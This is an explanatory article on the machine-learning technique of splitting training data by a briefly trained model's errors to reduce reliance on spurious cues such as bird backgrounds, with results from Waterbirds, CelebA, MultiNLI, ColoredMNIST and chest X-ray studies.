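# Splitting training data by an early model's errors: how it works, why early models rely on background cues, and when it fails

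## Groups, environments and spurious cues

Splitting training data by an early model's errors is a machine-learning technique for making classifiers less dependent on misleading cues. A classifier learns from labelled examples to assign classes to new ones, such as "waterbird" or "landbird" to a photograph. If most waterbirds in the training photographs sit on water, a classifier can score well by recognising water, but it will then fail on a duck in a forest. The technique begins by training a first model only briefly. Ideally, the examples this model gets wrong are the ones whose background is unusual for their class, and a second round of training can use them to weaken the dependence on background. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) and *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposed closely related versions at the same time.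 The technique is appealing because the established remedies need extra labels that most datasets lack, while a first model's errors are easy to collect.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the evidence comes from the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020) so that they could control the misleading cue, the background. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted them onto new scenes. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. The dataset labels seabirds (such as gulls and pelicans) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and every other species as a landbird. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background and 5% on the other.

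The training set has 4,795 images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule that uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, is right on 4,555 images (95%) and wrong on the other 240. The 56 waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of the data, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and still be 98.8% accurate.

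The background here is a spurious feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The bird is the core feature, whose relation to the label holds wherever people will use the model. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) call a correlation spurious if one would not expect it to hold in future data as it did in past data. By that definition, nothing inside a pooled training set marks a cue as spurious. The link between water and waterbirds is real in those 4,795 images, and it would be useful to someone who only photographs birds in their usual habitat.

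In this literature, a group is the set of examples that share a class label and a value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has four groups. The minority groups are the two small ones, where the background is typical of the other class.

Some of the species labels are also wrong, whatever the background. A class list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still labels the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water birds, although none of them lives on water and the same list labels the Green-tailed Towhee as a land bird. All three names contain the letters "tern", so the likely cause is a careless text search for terns.

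### What standard training optimises

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the *n* training examples:

$$J_{\text{ERM}}(\theta)=\frac{\ell(x_1,y_1;\theta)+\dots+\ell(x_n,y_n;\theta)}{n}$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, and ℓ a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The average loss is the sum of each group's mean loss multiplied by that group's share of the data. Landbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on land by 62 to 1, so reducing the mean loss on landbirds on land lowers the average 62 times as much as the same reduction on waterbirds on land.

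Researchers therefore also report the worst-group error, which is the error rate on whichever group in the set *G* fares worst:

$$\max_{g\in G}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[f_\theta(x)\neq y]\ \big|\ g\big]$$

The bracket counts 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Worst-group accuracy is one minus this quantity. Liu and colleagues give the accuracy of an ERM model on each of the four groups, measured on test images:

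| Group | Training images | Share of training set | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

Weighting those accuracies by the training shares gives 97.3%, the average that Liu and colleagues report. The unweighted mean of the four is 85.4%. Sagawa and colleagues introduced this weighting convention. They balanced the backgrounds within each class in the validation and test sets, because a test set with the training proportions would contain too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on that group reliably. They then reweighted the average to match the training proportions. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, instead use the unweighted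 test accuracy, and their ERM model scores 93.6% on average and 74.9% on the worst group. Average accuracies on Waterbirds are therefore not always comparable between papers.

Large differences in worst-group accuracy also barely change the average. The ERM model that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence reached the same 97.3% average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, more than twelve points below the figure in the table. Because the worst group has a weight of 1.2% in the average, a gap of that size shifts the average by about 0.15 points. Liu and colleagues chose their training settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

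The 60.0% model made no mistakes on its training images in any group. It had fitted the 56 waterbirds on land without learning a rule that carried over to new ones. When Sagawa and colleagues made such fitting harder by penalizing large weights ten thousand times more strongly than usual, average training accuracy was still 97.6%, but accuracy on waterbirds on land fell to 35.7%, or 20 of the 56. So whether the minority group shows up as errors in the training data depends heavily on how closely the model has fitted that data, and any method that infers groups from training errors has to account for this.

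The minority images matter a great deal, though they make up only 5% of the data. When Roder and Schweighofer trained the same kind of network with and without these 240 images, removing them lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 33.4%. The network evidently learns something about birds even when the background always matches the label, since a rule based only on background would score zero, but most of its accuracy on the hard groups comes from the minority images.

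The problem persists in large pretrained models. Roder and Schweighofer also gave the Waterbirds test images to Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both images and text, without training it on the dataset, and told it to ignore the background. It scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% on the worst group. *SpurLens* (2025) cautions that a bird pasted into a bamboo forest makes an odd picture, so a model may make mistakes because the picture is odd rather than because it relies on the background. Even so, all the multimodal models in that study showed sizeable gaps on Waterbirds. But the dataset is mainly useful for studying training, because the experimenter adds the cue and can count exactly how often it misleads.

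### Minimising the loss of the worst group

If the groups are known, the obvious repair is to change the objective. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of the group that currently has the highest loss:

$$J_{\text{group DRO}}(\theta)=\max_{g\in G}\ L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g(\theta)$ is the mean loss over the training examples in group *g*. Taking the mean within each group removes the effect of its size, so the 56 waterbirds on land count for as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues derive the objective from a broader aim, which is good performance on every possible mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average can never exceed its largest term, so protecting against all mixtures comes down to protecting against the single worst group.

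The training procedure keeps a weight for every group. At each step, it draws a group at random and an example from that group. It raises the group's weight according to the loss on the example, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and then updates the model with a step proportional to the group's weight. Groups with high losses gradually dominate the updates.

A network large enough to fit every training image perfectly has zero loss in every group, which minimizes both the ERM and group DRO objectives. Switching to group DRO can therefore make a difference only if a penalty or early stopping keeps the network from fitting every image.

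### Environments and the invariance condition

A second family of methods, invariant learning, tries to make the model behave alike across subsets of the data, called environments, rather than achieve a low loss in each group. Arjovsky and colleagues describe environments as data from different places, times or measuring conditions. In their example, cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and in 90% of those from another. Grass predicts "cow" in both countries, but not equally well, and this variation reveals that it is a spurious cue. A cow's shape should be equally predictive in every environment.

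To test the idea, Arjovsky and colleagues made ColoredMNIST, a two-colour version of a standard set of handwritten digits. The recipe has three steps.

1. Digits 0 to 4 get the label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get the label 1.
2. A random 25% of the labels are flipped. The flipped label is the one the model has to predict.
3. Each digit is coloured red or green, with red standing for label 1. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment.

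The digit's shape therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in all three environments, while colour is correct for about 85% of the pooled training data. When the two disagree in training, colour is right more often. The ERM model in their experiment was 87.4% accurate in training and 17.1% accurate at test, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds thus give a model different reasons to use the spurious cue. Creager and colleagues point out that in ColoredMNIST's training data, color is a more reliable cue than digit shape. A learner with unlimited data would still choose color. In Waterbirds, apart from a few mislabelled species, the bird determines the label, and the background matches it only 95% of the time. A network that relies on the background there must have some other reason, and the usual suggestion is that backgrounds are easier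 to learn.

The invariance condition states the aim of invariant learning exactly. Write Φ(*x*) for the representation, meaning whatever the model extracts from an input before its final decision. The expected label, given the representation, must be the same in every pair of environments $e_1$ and $e_2$:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\ e_1]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\ e_2]\quad\text{for every value } h$$

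ColoredMNIST illustrates the condition. A representation that keeps only colour fails it. If the two labels are about equally common, the expected label for a red digit is 0.8 in the first training environment and 0.9 in the second. The condition holds for a representation that keeps only shape, since the expected label for a digit from 5 to 9 is 0.75 in both training environments and at test. The condition alone is not sufficient, because a representation that maps every image to the same value can satisfy it without helping to predict the label. Invariant methods therefore also train for a low loss.

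How the data is divided matters as much as which objective is used. The worst-case objective helps little when applied to the two training environments of ColoredMNIST, because a colour rule is right at least 80% of the time in each, while a shape rule is right 75% of the time. If the same images are grouped by label and colour instead, the colour rule scores zero in the groups where the two disagree, while the shape rule still scores 75% in every group. The invariance condition can work with a smaller difference, such as the colour rule's 80% and 90% accuracy in the two environments, but it needs some difference. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves of a dataset are useless as environments, since both follow the same distribution. Splitting on an arbitrary variable may also create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation that the method is meant to find.

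### Why the labels are usually missing

Group DRO needs to know the group of every training example, and invariant learning needs to know its environment. This information is available for Waterbirds because the researchers pasted in the backgrounds themselves. In other datasets, someone has to supply it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a classifier for toxic online comments, where annotators would have to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. Creager and colleagues add that privacy rules can make such information unavailable. Medical datasets may record the scanner, hospital and department behind each image, but it may still be unclear which of these should define the environments.

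Annotating a cue costs money, but the bigger problem is that someone must first know the cue exists. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reviews earlier remedies and finds that they typically require this knowledge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own method still partly depends on it, because they use a small validation set with group labels to choose settings. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) argues that annotators bring their own biases, that different models are misled by different cues, and that some of the patterns that mislead a network may be invisible to people. If so, even a well-funded annotation effort could label the wrong cue.

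The group labels need not be perfect, though. Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO with inexact groups on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. They replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the true groups and 37.8% for ERM under the same strong penalty. Choosing lipstick required already suspecting gender, so the experiment does not remove the need to know the cue. It does suggest that a rough grouping can provide most of the benefit, and the mistakes of a briefly trained model might supply one.

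## The error split and which examples it catches

Turning a model's mistakes into a division of the training data takes three steps.

1. Train a classifier, the reference model, on the whole training set with ERM, and stop after *T* steps.
2. Run the reference model on the same training examples and collect the ones it misclassifies. These form the error set.
3. Treat the error set and the remaining examples as two environments, or cross this division with the class label to get groups.

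If $\hat f_T$ is the reference model after *T* steps, the error set is

$$E=\{(x_i,y_i):\ \hat f_T(x_i)\neq y_i\}$$

and the error split is the division of the training data into *E* and everything else. Nobody has to name the spurious feature at any point.

If the reference model for Waterbirds had learned only the background, it would misclassify the 240 minority images and no others, and dividing each class into correctly and incorrectly classified images would recover all four groups. This works because there are only two classes, so an image's label and whether the model got it wrong determine what the model predicted. That prediction can then replace the missing background label.

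Training has to stop early because a network that fits every image leaves the error set empty. In their method, Just Train Twice (JTT), Liu and colleagues count *T* in epochs, or complete passes through the training data. They stop after 60 epochs on Waterbirds, one on CelebA, and two on each of two language datasets. Because Waterbirds is so small, the amount of training differs less than the epoch counts do. Sixty epochs on Waterbirds take about 4,500 model updates, and one epoch on CelebA takes about 1,270. Creager and colleagues trained their Waterbirds reference model for a single epoch.

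### The argument for the split

The case for using early errors has four premises:

1. The spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature.
2. Networks learn easier features first, so a briefly trained model relies mainly on the spurious one.
3. That model's errors therefore fall on the examples where the spurious feature points to the wrong label.
4. A second round of training that uses the split produces a model that no longer relies on the spurious feature.

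Any of these can fail while the others hold. The claim about where the errors fall also depends on few errors having other causes. A briefly trained model may also misclassify a blurred photograph or an example from a rare class, or its prediction may count as an error only because the example's label is wrong. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) found mislabeled examples in JTT's error sets. If a dataset has group labels, researchers can check the claim directly by counting the errors in each group.

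### Earlier uses of a model's mistakes

The idea of learning from a first model's mistakes is older than the two 2021 papers. Much of the early work was on language, and it often used MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Words such as "never" in the second sentence are a spurious cue for contradiction, and heavy word overlap between the sentences is a spurious cue for entailment.

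Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, trained simple text classifiers for five epochs and recorded after each epoch which examples they got right. They called an example forgettable if the classifier never got it right, or got it right and later wrong. For a classifier that ignored word order, 63,390 of the 392,703 training examples were forgettable. In the full training set, 31.5% of contradictions contained a negative word, compared with 10.4% of other examples. Among the forgettable examples, the figures were 9.9% and 11.5%, so a negative word no longer indicated a contradiction.

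They then took BERT, a pretrained language model that they had already trained on the full dataset, and trained it further on the forgettable examples alone. Its accuracy on a test set designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut rose from 62.9% to 70.5%. Further training on the same number of randomly chosen examples gave 63.6%, so the gain came from the choice of examples.

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trained two networks side by side. The first used a loss that gave more weight to examples that were already easy for it, which reinforced its early tendencies, and the second gave more weight to examples that were hard for the first. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) trained a copy of the main model on a small random sample, then ran it on the rest of the training data, which the copy could not have memorised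 because it had never seen it. JTT's reference model is judged on the same examples it trained on, so the choice of when to stop training matters more.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) used a first model with 4 million parameters and a main model with 110 million. The researchers sorted 1,000 of the small model's most confident mistakes on MultiNLI by hand. In 43% of them, the model had predicted contradiction and the second sentence contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment and the two sentences shared at least five words. Most of these mistakes therefore fit one of two known shortcuts, but the model's less confident mistakes may not follow the same pattern.

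Creager and colleagues reached the error split through Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), which searches for the two environments that most strongly violate the invariance condition for a given reference model. When nearly all the model's predictions are highly confident, a simplified version of this search separates the errors from the correct predictions. They note that this is equivalent to the first stage of JTT, which Liu and colleagues had proposed independently. EIIL then passes the split to invariant learning or group DRO, while JTT gives the errors extra weight in a second round of ordinary training.

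The two methods also did not always use the same split. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues ran the full search, with 20,000 optimisation steps, so those results are not strictly for the error split. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, they split directly by errors because the full search was slower and brought no improvement.

### Weights, clusters and moving targets

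Several methods use a first model's outputs without dividing the data into errors and non-errors. One option is to give every example its own weight. Utama and colleagues, in one version of their method, weight an example by one minus the probability that the first model gives to the correct label. Nam and colleagues compare the losses of their two networks:

$$W(x)=\frac{\ell_B(x,y)}{\ell_B(x,y)+\ell_D(x,y)}$$

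Here $\ell_B$ is the loss of the deliberately biased network and $\ell_D$ is the loss of the network intended for use. The weight approaches one when $\ell_B$ is much larger than $\ell_D$. The error split records only whether the early model misclassified an image. In a two-class problem, an image whose correct label gets a probability of 0.49 enters the error set just as one at 0.01 does, while an image at 0.51 stays out. But the split produces discrete groups, which group DRO needs and researchers can inspect.

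GEORGE, a 2020 method by Sohoni and colleagues, also produces discrete groups. It clusters a reference model's outputs within each class and passes the clusters to group DRO. It can find more than two subgroups per class, but the clusters need not match the model's mistakes. When Creager and colleagues ran it on ColoredMNIST, it scored 12.8% on the test set, slightly below ERM's 13.8%. They suspect the noisy labels caused this, because each of GEORGE's groups contains only one class. But single-class groups split by colour would have been enough to expose the colour rule, so the clusters may not have separated the colours.

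The closest relative of the error split is a method that keeps choosing the hardest examples afresh. It minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest loss:

$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i\in S_\alpha(\theta)}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

The set $S_\alpha(\theta)$ changes during training because it depends on the current model, whereas the error set *E* stays fixed because it depends only on the reference model.

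This difference appears to matter a great deal. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on Waterbirds, minimising CVaR gave a worst-group accuracy of 75.9%, while JTT reached 86.7%. At some points in training, the high-loss set contained as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land, whereas JTT's error set always contained nearly 90% of them. On CelebA, the high-loss set caught only 13% of the blond men, against almost 95% for JTT. The CelebA gap is partly due to set size, because the chosen α limited the high-loss set to about 1,390 pictures, roughly a tenth as many as in JTT's error set.

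Liu and colleagues then modified JTT to recompute the error set from the second model at regular intervals, retuning all the settings each time. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with an update every 10 epochs, 72.1% with one every 20, 86.8% with one every 30 and 88.6% with one every 50. Occasional updates did no harm, but frequent ones evidently hurt, probably because minority images drop out of the error set and lose their extra weight as soon as the second model fits them. Liu and colleagues list the advantage of a fixed set as still unexplained.

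### What the error sets contain

To find out which examples JTT had selected, Liu and colleagues compared its error sets with the true group labels, which the training had not used. They defined the worst group as the one on which an ERM model has the lowest test accuracy. Recall is the share of that group that ends up in the error set, and precision is the share of the error set that belongs to the group. The last column in the table, the size of the error set relative to the data, can be computed from the other three as recall times base rate divided by precision.

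| Dataset | Recall of worst group | Precision | Base rate in training data | Error set as share of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% | about 5% |
| CelebA | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% | about 9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | about 30% |
| CivilComments | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% | about 11% |

The error sets contain most of the worst group in every dataset, but that group always makes up less than a fifth of the error set. Recall also has to be judged relative to the size of the error set. The MultiNLI error set is about 30% of the data, and a random sample of that size would contain about 30% of any group. Its recall of 67.1% is therefore a much weaker result than the 87.5% on Waterbirds, where the error set is only about 5% of the data.

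Liu and colleagues also report each group's enrichment, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. An enrichment of 1 means the group is as common among the errors as it is overall. Enrichment also equals the reference model's error rate on the group divided by its error rate on the whole training set, so readers can reconstruct the error set from the published figures.

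For Waterbirds, a recall of 87.5% means the error set contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. If those 49 are 19.1% of the error set, the set has about 257 images. The other groups' counts follow, to within an image or two, from their enrichments: 6.97 for landbirds on water, 2.40 for waterbirds on water and 0.02 for landbirds on land.

| Group | Training images | Images in error set | Share of group caught | Share of error set |
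|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 87.5% | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 37% | 26% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 13% | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% | 2% |

The error set contains 117 of the 240 minority images (49%), and these make up 46% of the set. Ideally, it would contain all the minority images and nothing else, but more than half of it consists of waterbirds on water, whose background matches their class. It also misses most landbirds on water, because the reference model classifies them correctly.

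Liu and colleagues attribute the surplus of waterbirds to class imbalance. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so a model that can't yet tell the classes apart reliably is right more often if it leans towards predicting "landbird". The error rates for the four groups fit this account well. The model is nearly always wrong on waterbirds on land, where both the background and the class frequencies favour the wrong answer, and almost never wrong on landbirds on land, where both favour the right one. Its error rates for the other two groups, where the two influences conflict, lie in between.

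The effect is easier to see when the split is broken down by class. Of the 72 misclassified landbirds, 68 (94%) are on water. Only 49 of the 185 misclassified waterbirds (26%) are on land, but that is still about five times the proportion among all waterbirds.

A recent alternative to the error set, proposed in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026), uses a fully trained model and flags the training images whose predicted class changes when they are blurred. On Waterbirds it flagged 462 images, catching 70.4% of the minority images with a precision of 36.6%. It caught more minority images than JTT's error set did but also raised more false alarms, most of them landbirds on land. It did better than JTT on landbirds on water (70.7% caught) but worse on waterbirds on land (69.6%). Kumar then grouped the images by flag and class label and sampled the four groups equally in a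 second round of training. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. These are single runs on one dataset, without a matched comparison with JTT.

### Separating the cue from the class

A model can make more errors on a class simply because it is rare, so high recall does not prove that the reference model relied on the spurious feature. A fairer test is to compare groups within a class, which differ only in the cue. The background clearly affects the errors in both classes. The error rate for waterbirds is 87.5% on land backgrounds and 13% on water, while for landbirds it is 37% on water and 0.1% on land.

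The published recalls and enrichments yield approximate error rates for CelebA and MultiNLI as well:

| Dataset and class | Error rate when the cue points to the wrong label | Error rate when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond | 95% (men) | 49% (women) |
| CelebA, not blond | 0.1% (women) | 3% (men) |
| MultiNLI, contradiction | 41% (no negation) | 6% (negation) |
| MultiNLI, neutral | 67% (negation) | 33% (no negation) |
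| MultiNLI, entailment | 35% (negation) | 22% (no negation) |

On MultiNLI, the cue raises the error rate in all three classes, although the error set is large and consists mostly of other examples. Blond men on CelebA also fit the argument. But only 15% of the pictures show blond hair, and the reference model also misclassifies about half of the blond women, who make up roughly three quarters of the error set. Among people without blond hair, the cue misleads on women but most of the errors are on men, which doesn't fit the argument. The two published enrichment figures may have been transposed, because an ERM model's test accuracy is higher on those men (99.3%) than on those women (95.1%).

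CivilComments has the highest recall in the audit but is the weakest evidence that early errors track a spurious feature. The suspected feature is a mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion or a gender. For each of the eight identities, toxic comments that mention it are enriched in the error set by a factor of 8.48 to 8.58, because the reference model misclassified 96% to 97% of them. It misclassified at most 1% of the non-toxic comments that mention an identity. The model therefore labelled almost every comment that mentions an identity as non-toxic, and its errors on these comments are almost exactly the toxic ones.

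Creager and colleagues encountered the extreme case of this on the same dataset. They chose their reference model by the final model's worst-group accuracy on validation data, and the model they selected gave every comment the same label. The error split was therefore identical to the division by class, yet using it raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%. Liu and colleagues observe that balancing the two labels on CivilComments gives a worst-group accuracy comparable to that of group DRO. A gain on this dataset can therefore come from correcting the class imbalance, without any information about identities.

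### Individual images or group proportions

The error set might help because it picks out informative images, or because it contains the groups in useful proportions. Liu and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by replacing each image in the error set with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. The swap could change little for waterbirds on land, since 49 of the 56 were already in the set. But it replaced most of the landbirds on water and nearly all of the waterbirds on water, so the choice of individual images in those groups does not seem to matter much.

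The proportions of the groups in the error set matter more. When Liu and colleagues removed all the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. The second model did better with these images included, even though they are not minority examples. For similar removal tests, they caution that they kept settings tuned for the full error set, which could account for part of the loss.

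A looser swap supports the same reading. Liu and colleagues drew replacements from all the images whose background matches their class, whichever class that was. About 77% of those images are landbirds on land, so roughly 108 of the 140 replacements would be expected to be landbirds on land, compared with four in the original error set. Worst-group accuracy dropped markedly. It dropped only slightly when they did the same with images whose background does not match their class.

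Liu and colleagues also used the true group labels to identify every image whose background pointed to the wrong class, then gave all of these images extra weight as a single set. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds, more than ten points below JTT. On CelebA, the same approach reached 57.2%, compared with 81.1% for JTT.

Class balance may explain the Waterbirds result. Landbirds make up 77% of the minority images, the same share as in the full training set, so adding weight to all the minority images leaves waterbirds as rare as before. JTT's error set, by contrast, is 72% waterbirds. Part of its advantage therefore seems to come from correcting the class imbalance, which is not part of the argument from easy cues. A reference model that relied only on the background would lose that benefit unless the second round of training also took the class label into account.

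## Experiments on which cues a network learns first

The case for the error split depends on a briefly trained network relying mainly on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues found indirect support for this on Waterbirds, where EIIL worked better with a reference model trained for one epoch than with models trained for longer. They suspected, but did not test, that ERM relies on easy features such as background colour early in training, which makes accuracy differ sharply between the groups, and that these differences later fade.

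The observation also has a simpler explanation. Their fully trained ERM model classified every training image correctly, which left little difference between the groups to exploit, whatever the network had learned first. The result therefore explains why a late model makes a poor reference, but doesn't prove that an early one relies on the background. A better clue is that EIIL, using the one-epoch model, placed most images from both minority groups in the same environment, as expected if the model's outputs followed the background. Liu and colleagues, who trained their reference model for many more epochs on the same dataset, describe the spurious cues as easy to learn, but they say it is an open question why early-stopped models pick them up so consistently.

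### Swapping the cue and the target

Nam and colleagues tested whether ease of learning matters by keeping two features paired and swapping which one the network had to predict. They used two kinds of data. The first was a version of ColoredMNIST in which each of the ten digits usually appears in its own colour. The second was Corrupted CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of ten kinds of object, each usually shown with its own type of image corruption. They made two versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10 with different sets of corruptions.

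In all three datasets, the cue matched the target in 99% of the training images. The researchers trained one network to predict the digit, with colour as the misleading cue, and another to predict the colour, with the digit as the cue. For comparison, they trained networks on data in which the two features were unrelated. The test images contained every combination equally often, so a network that followed only the cue would be right 10% of the time.

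| Dataset | Target | Misleading cue | Accuracy after biased training | Accuracy after unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | Digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| ColoredMNIST | Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 1 | Object | Corruption | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 1 | Corruption | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 2 | Object | Corruption | 21.07% | 79.65% |
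| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 2 | Corruption | Object | 98.64% | 99.80% |

When colour and digit were correlated in the training data, accuracy roughly halved for digit recognition but didn't change for colour recognition. When corruption and object were correlated, accuracy fell even more for object recognition and only slightly for corruption recognition. The correlation was equally strong in both directions, so its strength can't explain the asymmetry.

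Nam and colleagues conclude that a cue does harm only if it is easier to learn than the target. They call a bias malignant if a network trained on the biased data is less accurate on balanced test images than one trained on unbiased data, and benign otherwise. Colour is a malignant bias for a network learning digits, while digit shape is benign for one learning colours.

These labels describe the outcome, and "easier" is meant to explain it. That would be circular if the only evidence that colour is easier were that the network relied on it. The last column of the table provides some independent evidence. Without any bias, the networks identified colours perfectly and corruptions more than 99% of the time, but digits only 96% of the time and objects 80%. High final accuracy doesn't prove that a cue is learned quickly, but it suggests it.

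In this ten-digit version of ColoredMNIST, shape is a more reliable cue than colour, whereas colour is more reliable in the two-colour version that Arjovsky and colleagues made. If a network still relies on colour in the ten-digit version, something other than greater reliability must explain it, which makes this version the closer match to Waterbirds.

How often the cue matches the label still matters. Digit accuracy was 77.6% when colour matched the digit in 95% of the training images, but only 35.3% when it matched in 99.5%. On the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, object accuracy fell from 45.2% to 17.9% over the same range. All four figures are above the 10% expected from guessing, so the networks had learned something about the digits and objects.

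### How the losses diverge during training

Nam and colleagues also tracked the training loss, because final accuracy does not show the order in which a network learns cues. They call an example bias-aligned if a rule based only on the cue would classify it correctly, and bias-conflicting if that rule would get it wrong. On Waterbirds, the bias-conflicting examples would be the two minority groups.

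Under a malignant bias, the loss on bias-aligned examples quickly fell to near zero. The loss on bias-conflicting examples rose at first and began to fall only once the first loss was near zero. The rise means that the network assigned less and less probability to the correct answer, as it would if it were learning to infer the digit from the colour. If the network had merely been slower to learn unusual examples, their loss would have fallen slowly from the start. Under a benign bias, the two losses were almost indistinguishable.

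The error split depends on a period like this, when examples with a misleading cue have high losses and the others have low ones. In the curves, the period ends because the network eventually fits the conflicting examples too. Nam and colleagues compare the pattern to earlier findings on noisy labels, in which networks learned common patterns before they memorised randomly labelled examples. This order of learning would also explain why JTT's error sets contain mislabelled examples.

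### The same test on chest X-rays

In *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) repeated the swap with chest X-rays. They took 5,000 images of pneumonia patients from one collection and 5,000 of healthy people from another, then added 500 of each with the sources reversed. They converted every image to the same file format so that a network could not use the format to identify the source. A network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned to recognise the source, while one trained to recognise the source showed almost no sign of using the patient's health.

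The researchers measured the damage by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 50%. The pneumonia network's AUC was 96.5% on test images with the usual pairing of source and health, but 31.2% on images with the reverse pairing, where it usually ranked healthy people above sick ones.

In the same study's second dataset, the target was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the misleading cue was the patient's gender. Gender followed the usual pattern in 89% of the training images, close to the 91% for source in the pneumonia data. The AUC was 89.4% on images that followed the pattern and 77.2% on the others, a gap of 12 points, compared with 65 in the pneumonia data. This suggests that two cues can match the label about equally often and still affect a network very differently. The comparison is not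 controlled, however, because the datasets also differ in target and size (1,800 images against 11,000).

### Measuring bird and background separately

Losses can be used to tell which examples a network gets right, but not which part of the image it used. To find out, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, gave partly trained networks one feature at a time. They used a third version of ColoredMNIST, with five classes of two digits each and a colour that matches the class 99.5% of the time. Up to the second epoch, colour determined almost all of the network's output on the majority examples they plotted. Early in training on Waterbirds, giving the network only the background changed its output little, while giving it only the bird changed the output a great deal.

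In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on Waterbirds. Every few epochs, they recorded its logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. They averaged the logits over landbirds on land, separately for the full images, the birds alone and the backgrounds alone. The logits for the backgrounds settled much sooner than those for the birds.

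This is the most direct evidence that a network trained on Waterbirds learns the background first. But the curves come from only one group, in which the background and the class frequencies favour the same answer. A general drift towards predicting "landbird" could raise the scores for any input, so the difference between the two curves is more informative than the height of either. Curves for the waterbirds would be a stricter test.

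The two Waterbirds measurements also share a weakness. The training pictures all include scenery, so a network's weak response to an isolated bird may partly reflect how different that picture is from the ones it was trained on.

### Background reliance in fully trained networks

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) controlled for such artefacts in *Noise or Signal*. They took photographs of nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. In one test set, each new background came from a picture of the same class as the object, and in another it came from a picture of a random class. Both sets consist of pasted pictures, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of the background.

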